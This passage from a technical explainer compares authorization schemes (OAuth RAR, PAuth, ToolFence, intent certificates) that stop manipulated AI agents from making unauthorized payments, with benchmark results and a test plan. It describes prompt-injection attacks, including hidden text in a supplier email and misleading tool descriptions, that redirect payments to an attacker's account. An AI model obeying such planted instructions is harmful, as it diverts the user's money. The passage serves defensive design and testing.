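- Some values don't exist yet when the user approves the task. "Pay a quarter of my balance" depends on a number that a server returns later.

MCP's rules weaken the first two reasons, because they let a server work out the required scopes from the arguments of a call. The accounting server could in principle have a separate scope for each combination of supplier and exact amount. It could name the scope for one payment in its 403 reply, provided that the authorization server can interpret it. The server therefore wouldn't have to list all 20 million scopes (40 suppliers times 500,000 amounts in cents up to €5,000).

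The bookkeeper would then have to approve each payment separately. Sharma and colleagues also object to this, because people can't check a long stream of calls and eventually turn on automatic approval. This objection and the one about values that don't exist yet are harder to answer than the one about combinations.

### What Rich Authorization Requests can express

OAuth already has a standard for approving exact values. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define the `authorization_details` field, which can describe a single payment. For invoice 2291, Desk Agent could request this:

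```json
[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "locations": ["https://accounting.example/mcp"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1240.00" },
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(the supplier's account number)" }
  }
]
```

The authorization server asks the bookkeeper to approve these details and attaches them to the token. The accounting server then has to enforce them. OAuth can therefore express "€1,240 to this account", as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that each call would still need its own approval, but a single approval can cover several calls if the client knows the values beforehand. One example from Lodderstedt and colleagues combines permission to read account information with permission for one payment.

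A computed value is more difficult. To pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the agent would have to read the balance first and then request a payment of exactly $100. The user would see the $100 on the approval page but would have to check the division. An API designer could instead define a custom field for the formula, which the standard allows. The bank making the payment would still need reliable evidence of the balance at the other bank, which the standard doesn't provide.

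The standard also leaves a lot of work to each service. An authorization server must reject any type of request it doesn't know, and there is no general way to tell whether one request permits more than another. The payment example has no field for the number of payments, so the service must decide whether the token works once or repeatedly.

*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for clients to look up the types of authorization details a service supports. The February version of the draft also lets a server refuse a call and return the exact details to request next. This would improve step-up authorization, because the approval page could show the amount and the account number. But if a misled model made the refused call, the page would show the attacker's account number, and the bookkeeper would have to notice it.

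Finer permissions are therefore enough when the amount and recipient are known at the start, as they usually are for an invoice. When a task's values come from later steps, finer permissions are enough only if the user is willing to approve each value.

### How PAuth checks a computed payment

Sharma and colleagues built PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), which treats the user's task as the approval. Each server works out which calls it should receive and asks the user about any others. In their example, a user with a $400 Citi card balance tells an agent to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account.

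1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it. Both banks receive the text and the definitions of the available tools.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program. The model reads only the task and the tool definitions, so planted text in a tool result can't influence it.
3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines the bank's own call, which the researchers call a slice. Chase's slice is `Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)/4)`.
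4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi checks this call against its own slice and returns the number 400 in a signed envelope, which also records the call that produced it.
5. The agent calls Chase's transfer tool with the amount $100 and attaches Citi's envelope.
6. Chase verifies the signature, computes 400 ÷ 4 = 100, and makes the payment.

| Call that Chase receives | Result |
|---|---|
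| $100 to the Citi card, with Citi's envelope | Chase pays |
| $101 to the Citi card, with Citi's envelope | Chase asks the user |
| $100 to another account, with Citi's envelope | Chase asks the user |
| $100 to the Citi card, with a forged envelope | Chase drops the call |

The slice also includes conditions, so if the user wants to pay only when the balance is above $1,000, Chase checks the balance too. In a longer example, a user asks for the cheapest product under $80. The bank pays only if the shop's signed replies show that the price was within the budget, that the agent put the item in the cart, and that the payment equals the cart total.

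For the task "pay invoice 2291", the accounting server would allow only a payment whose amount and account number come from its own record of that invoice, so the attack with white text in the supplier's email would fail. The agent also couldn't copy the attacker's account number into the record first, because the task doesn't include a call to `update_invoice`.

PAuth may not stop an agent from making the same payment twice. Each of its rules lists the tool, the expected arguments, the conditions and the earlier results it depends on, but Sharma and colleagues don't describe a counter that limits how many times a rule can be used. They intend the permission to end with the task, although the attacks they tested didn't include an exact repeat of a payment. A firm would have to check this itself, since Hagverdiyev's trial run showed that agents sometimes pay twice.

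### PAuth's results on AuthBench

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, a benchmark they built by adding shopping tasks to AgentDojo. It has 100 tasks in total. PAuth accepted the correct calls for all 100 without asking the user. It also stopped all 634 adversarial calls, which changed an argument, used a different tool or skipped a condition. The server asked the user about each of these, so a careless user could still let one through.

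The 634 blocked calls follow mostly from the design, like the zero in the paired-replay experiment. Once a server has the correct formula, comparing exact values will catch any changed amount. The 100 accepted tasks are more informative because a language model had to translate each request correctly. GPT-4.1 did this for all 100, and three other models made no mistakes on the subsets they were given.

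But the researchers had rewritten some requests to make this possible. With AgentDojo's original wording, PAuth accepted only 71 of the 100 tasks without asking the user. For example, one original request was to update the rent payment for next month, and the rewritten version added the new amount, 1,200. The 71 per cent figure is probably a better guide to how often PAuth could avoid prompting ordinary users, although some of AgentDojo's requests are deliberately indirect.

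Even so, PAuth could save many approvals. Of the 100 tasks, 44 need at least three tool calls and 26 need at least five. Each server has to translate the task itself, which costs between $0.002 and $0.038, depending on the model. For 3,000 invoices a month and two servers, that would total $12 to $228 a month. The later checks use no language model. Sharma and colleagues call their overhead negligible but report no measurements of the delay.

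### Rules that ToolFence writes before the agent starts

PAuth requires changes at every participating service. *ToolFence* describes a system that runs between the agent and its tools, so the services don't have to change. Before the agent reads any mail or web pages, a separate model translates the user's request into permissions. This model receives only the request and tool definitions that the firm has reviewed, so a misleading description from a server can't add a permission.

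Each permission names a tool, the stage of the task at which the agent may use it, and the number of uses. It also gives the source of each argument:

- A fixed value comes from the user's request or from a trusted record.
- A derived value must appear in the result of a particular earlier tool call.
- A free value is one the agent may choose, such as the wording of a note.

ToolFence tracks these permissions with a Petri net, a model in which tokens move between places when certain conditions hold. For invoice 2291, one token marks how far the task has progressed, and another represents permission to pay €1,240 to the supplier once. Tool results go to a separate place. They can supply a value that a permission requires, but they can't create a new permission.

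Before the agent pays, ToolFence reserves the payment token. It removes the token if the payment succeeds and restores it if the payment definitely failed. If the outcome is unknown, the token stays reserved until someone finds out what happened. Reserving the token prevents a double payment after a lost reply and stops two agents from using the same permission at once.

Derived values can let an attack through. If the bookkeeper tells the agent to pay the account named in the supplier's email, a check that the account number came from that email could also accept a number that an attacker put there.

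The researchers tested ToolFence on four benchmarks that other groups had built. With Alibaba's model Qwen3-max, the results were:

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
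| ASB | Instructions in tool results and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Misleading tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over several records | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in all 15 combinations of benchmark and model that the researchers could complete. On AgentDojo, it increased the time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. These benchmarks are more independent tests than AuthBench, but the attackers hadn't adapted to ToolFence. The AgentLAB attacks, for example, were optimised against a different model and then left unchanged.

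Checking the arguments provides much of the protection. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, switching off that check raised the attack success rate from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent.

In another experiment, the researchers added one restriction at a time to permissions that ToolFence grants during a task. They then measured how many of 285 unauthorized calls it still accepted:

| Restrictions on the permission | Unauthorized calls accepted |
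|---|---|
| Tool | 254 |
| Tool and source of values | 231 |
| Tool, source and stage of the task | 118 |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 5 |

ToolFence accepted all the legitimate calls at every level. The researchers had deliberately added repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage to the test set, so the large drops in the last two rows don't prove that stages and counts matter most. All five remaining failures came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". A system that derives permissions from the request can't detect that someone has deceived the user.

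### Intent certificates

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that issues a short-lived certificate for each request. The certificate is kept on the gateway and records what the user asked for. It lists the permitted kinds of action (such as reading, creating or deleting), the records involved, limits on the effects, and an expiry time. The gateway derives the certificate only from the user's message, not from attachments or tool results.

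The gateway uses the certificate twice. It first removes tools the task does not need from the list the model sees. If the user asks for a summary of records, for example, the gateway hides the export tool. It then checks the arguments of each call. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the gateway should refuse a call that would enter 2,350. A call that passes may run immediately, or the gateway may turn it into a draft for a person to review.

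Zhu and Wang show that a certificate can only narrow the permissions that the firm's standing rules grant, even if the model that writes the certificate makes a mistake. But the gateway limits the agent to what the user asked for only if the certificate is accurate and the gateway correctly predicts what each call will do.

Accuracy was the problem in the main test with real models. The researchers wrote 34 tasks and ran each one three times with each of three open models, for 306 trials. In the 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the gateway ran none of the unsafe actions, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts. In 24 of these, the attacker had increased an amount, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch the change.

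The absence of unsafe actions is weak evidence of security because the agents also completed no task without review in the 108 harmless trials. They produced 36 drafts, and most of the other trials failed because the model wrote an invalid call. Zhu and Wang also didn't run the same models with only the standing rules, which had already prevented every unsafe action in an earlier test without language models.

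According to a later analysis of the same records, stricter checks would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts but also reduced the useful drafts from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang wrote these checks after seeing the failures, so the checks may work less well on new tasks. The system was also slow, with the slowest 5 per cent of trials taking at least 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model.

### Objections and the researchers' replies

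People often give vague instructions, and a server can't derive an exact permission from them. Sharma and colleagues reply that vague language is a separate problem, because OAuth grants the whole transfer scope even when the request is exact. They suggest that the agent restate an unclear task and ask the user to confirm it. They are right about OAuth, but a misled agent could restate the bookkeeper's "pay the supplier what we owe" with the attacker's account number. PAuth can highlight values the agent filled in, but the user must still review every task carefully. Users would probably read one prompt per task more carefully than one per call, though Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests that many would still miss a wrong number.

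The model may also mistranslate a clear request. Sharma and colleagues argue that such errors will nearly always lead to an extra prompt, because a wrong rule would permit an attack only if it happened to match the attacker's values. Their argument is convincing for a wrong amount or account number, but not for a missing condition. Suppose the bookkeeper writes "pay invoice 2291 if the manager has approved it" and the translation leaves out the approval. The server would then accept the payment without the manager's approval, as long as the amount and recipient were correct.

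One of PAuth's published slices also looks wrong. A user who has moved house asks the agent to change a standing order for rent so that it pays the new landlord. The slice searches for a standing order that already pays the new landlord, so the server would block the legitimate change unless the test data happened to contain one. Wrongly blocking a change is safer than wrongly allowing one, but two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and reported no faults, so an independent check would be useful.

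Zhu and Wang's results give another reason for caution about translation. Their three models identified the general kind of action correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of requests, but the exact records in only 18 to 58 per cent. This suggests that recognising a payment is much easier than working out its exact limits. The figures aren't directly comparable with those from AuthBench, which used different models and more explicit requests.

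Some tasks depend on what the agent reads. If the bookkeeper says "do what the auditor's letter asks", no system can write the rules before someone has opened the letter. PAuth asks the user in such cases, unless the agent has already put the letter's contents into the task. Zhu and Wang would issue a new certificate for each step. When a permission is missing, ToolFence asks a separate model, which can grant it. In the ASB test, agents under attack completed 44.3 per cent of their tasks with this review and 35.8 per cent without it. But the reviewing model may grant too much, because instructions spread over several records, as in AgentLAB's attacks, can make a harmful action look like a necessary step.

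PAuth also sends the user's task to the servers. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since a server can't check whether a call fits a task without having the task. They add that a server receives values from other servers only when it needs them for its own check. In the example, Chase receives the Citi balance, which the user may not have wanted to reveal. The researchers' software also sends the full text of the task to every connected server, even those the task doesn't involve. If the bookkeeper writes "pay invoice 2291 and tell our lawyer that we're disputing the next one", the exchange-rate server would receive the whole message. The bookkeeper could submit two separate tasks, or the software could send each task only to the servers it needs.

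PAuth works fully only if many services adopt it. If Citi doesn't sign its replies, Chase has no proof of the balance and has to ask the user. Sharma and colleagues suggest that services handling sensitive data adopt PAuth first, while firms run a trusted proxy for the others. The proxy would check each call and then use an ordinary OAuth token. This is practical, but anyone who breaks into the proxy gets its tokens.

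### Tasks that suit this approach

Task-scoped authorization works best when the request specifies the amount and recipient, or when both come from a record that outsiders can't change. Paying invoice 2291 is an example. It also suits payments that depend on several services, because fixed limits handle computed amounts poorly. Scheduled jobs can benefit too. The nightly agent has the same task every time, so someone can review the derived rules once and reuse them.

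Deriving permissions from the task suits open-ended work less well. "Sort out my inbox" gives a server almost nothing to check requests against. "Pay every invoice due this week" is clearer, but it would still be difficult for PAuth because its programs can't contain loops. The model has to write out each payment before the number of invoices is known. For such tasks, limits on amounts and recipients are more practical.

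Standing rules are also necessary because the request itself may be wrong. If someone tricks the bookkeeper into ordering a payment of €80,000, a task-scoped system will permit that payment. It also doesn't limit total payments across separate tasks. Sharma and colleagues see PAuth as an addition to rules written by administrators, and Zhu and Wang build on such rules directly. The firm should therefore keep its €5,000 limit, its list of approved suppliers and its daily total even if it also derives permissions from each task.

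For now, a firm can get much of the benefit without these research systems. For payments with known values, it can use Rich Authorization Requests if its services support them. Otherwise, the accounting server can fill in the amount and account number from the invoice record, so the model supplies only the invoice number.

### Test: change one argument in an approved task

The tester connects the accounting server to the bank's test system and approves one task, paying €1,240 from the supplier account to a particular account number for invoice 2291. A script then sends the calls.

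The tester has to send the altered calls before the correct payment. A correct payment sent first might use up the permission, and the server would then refuse all the later calls even if it never checked their arguments.

| Order | Call | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount of €1,240.01 | Refuse |
| 2 | Amount of €1,239.99 | Refuse |
| 3 | Account number of another approved supplier | Refuse |
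| 4 | Invoice 2292 instead of 2291 | Refuse |
| 5 | Payment from the payroll account | Refuse |
| 6 | The approved payment | Allow |
| 7 | The same payment again | Refuse |

If a system asks the user instead of refusing, the tester should decline. The bank's test records must show exactly one payment. If call 6 fails, the earlier refusals don't prove much, because the system may have been refusing everything. If call 7 succeeds, the firm needs a separate limit on the number of payments.

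To test a computed value, the tester sets a test balance of €400 and approves a payment of a quarter of the balance. The server must refuse €101 and accept €100. The tester then changes the balance to €800 and approves the same task again. The server must now refuse €100, because the correct amount is €200.

The tester also approves a task with a condition, such as paying only if the manager has signed, and leaves out the signature. The server must refuse the payment even though the amount and account number are correct. The tester should repeat this with several wordings of the request, since the model might translate one correctly and omit the condition from another.
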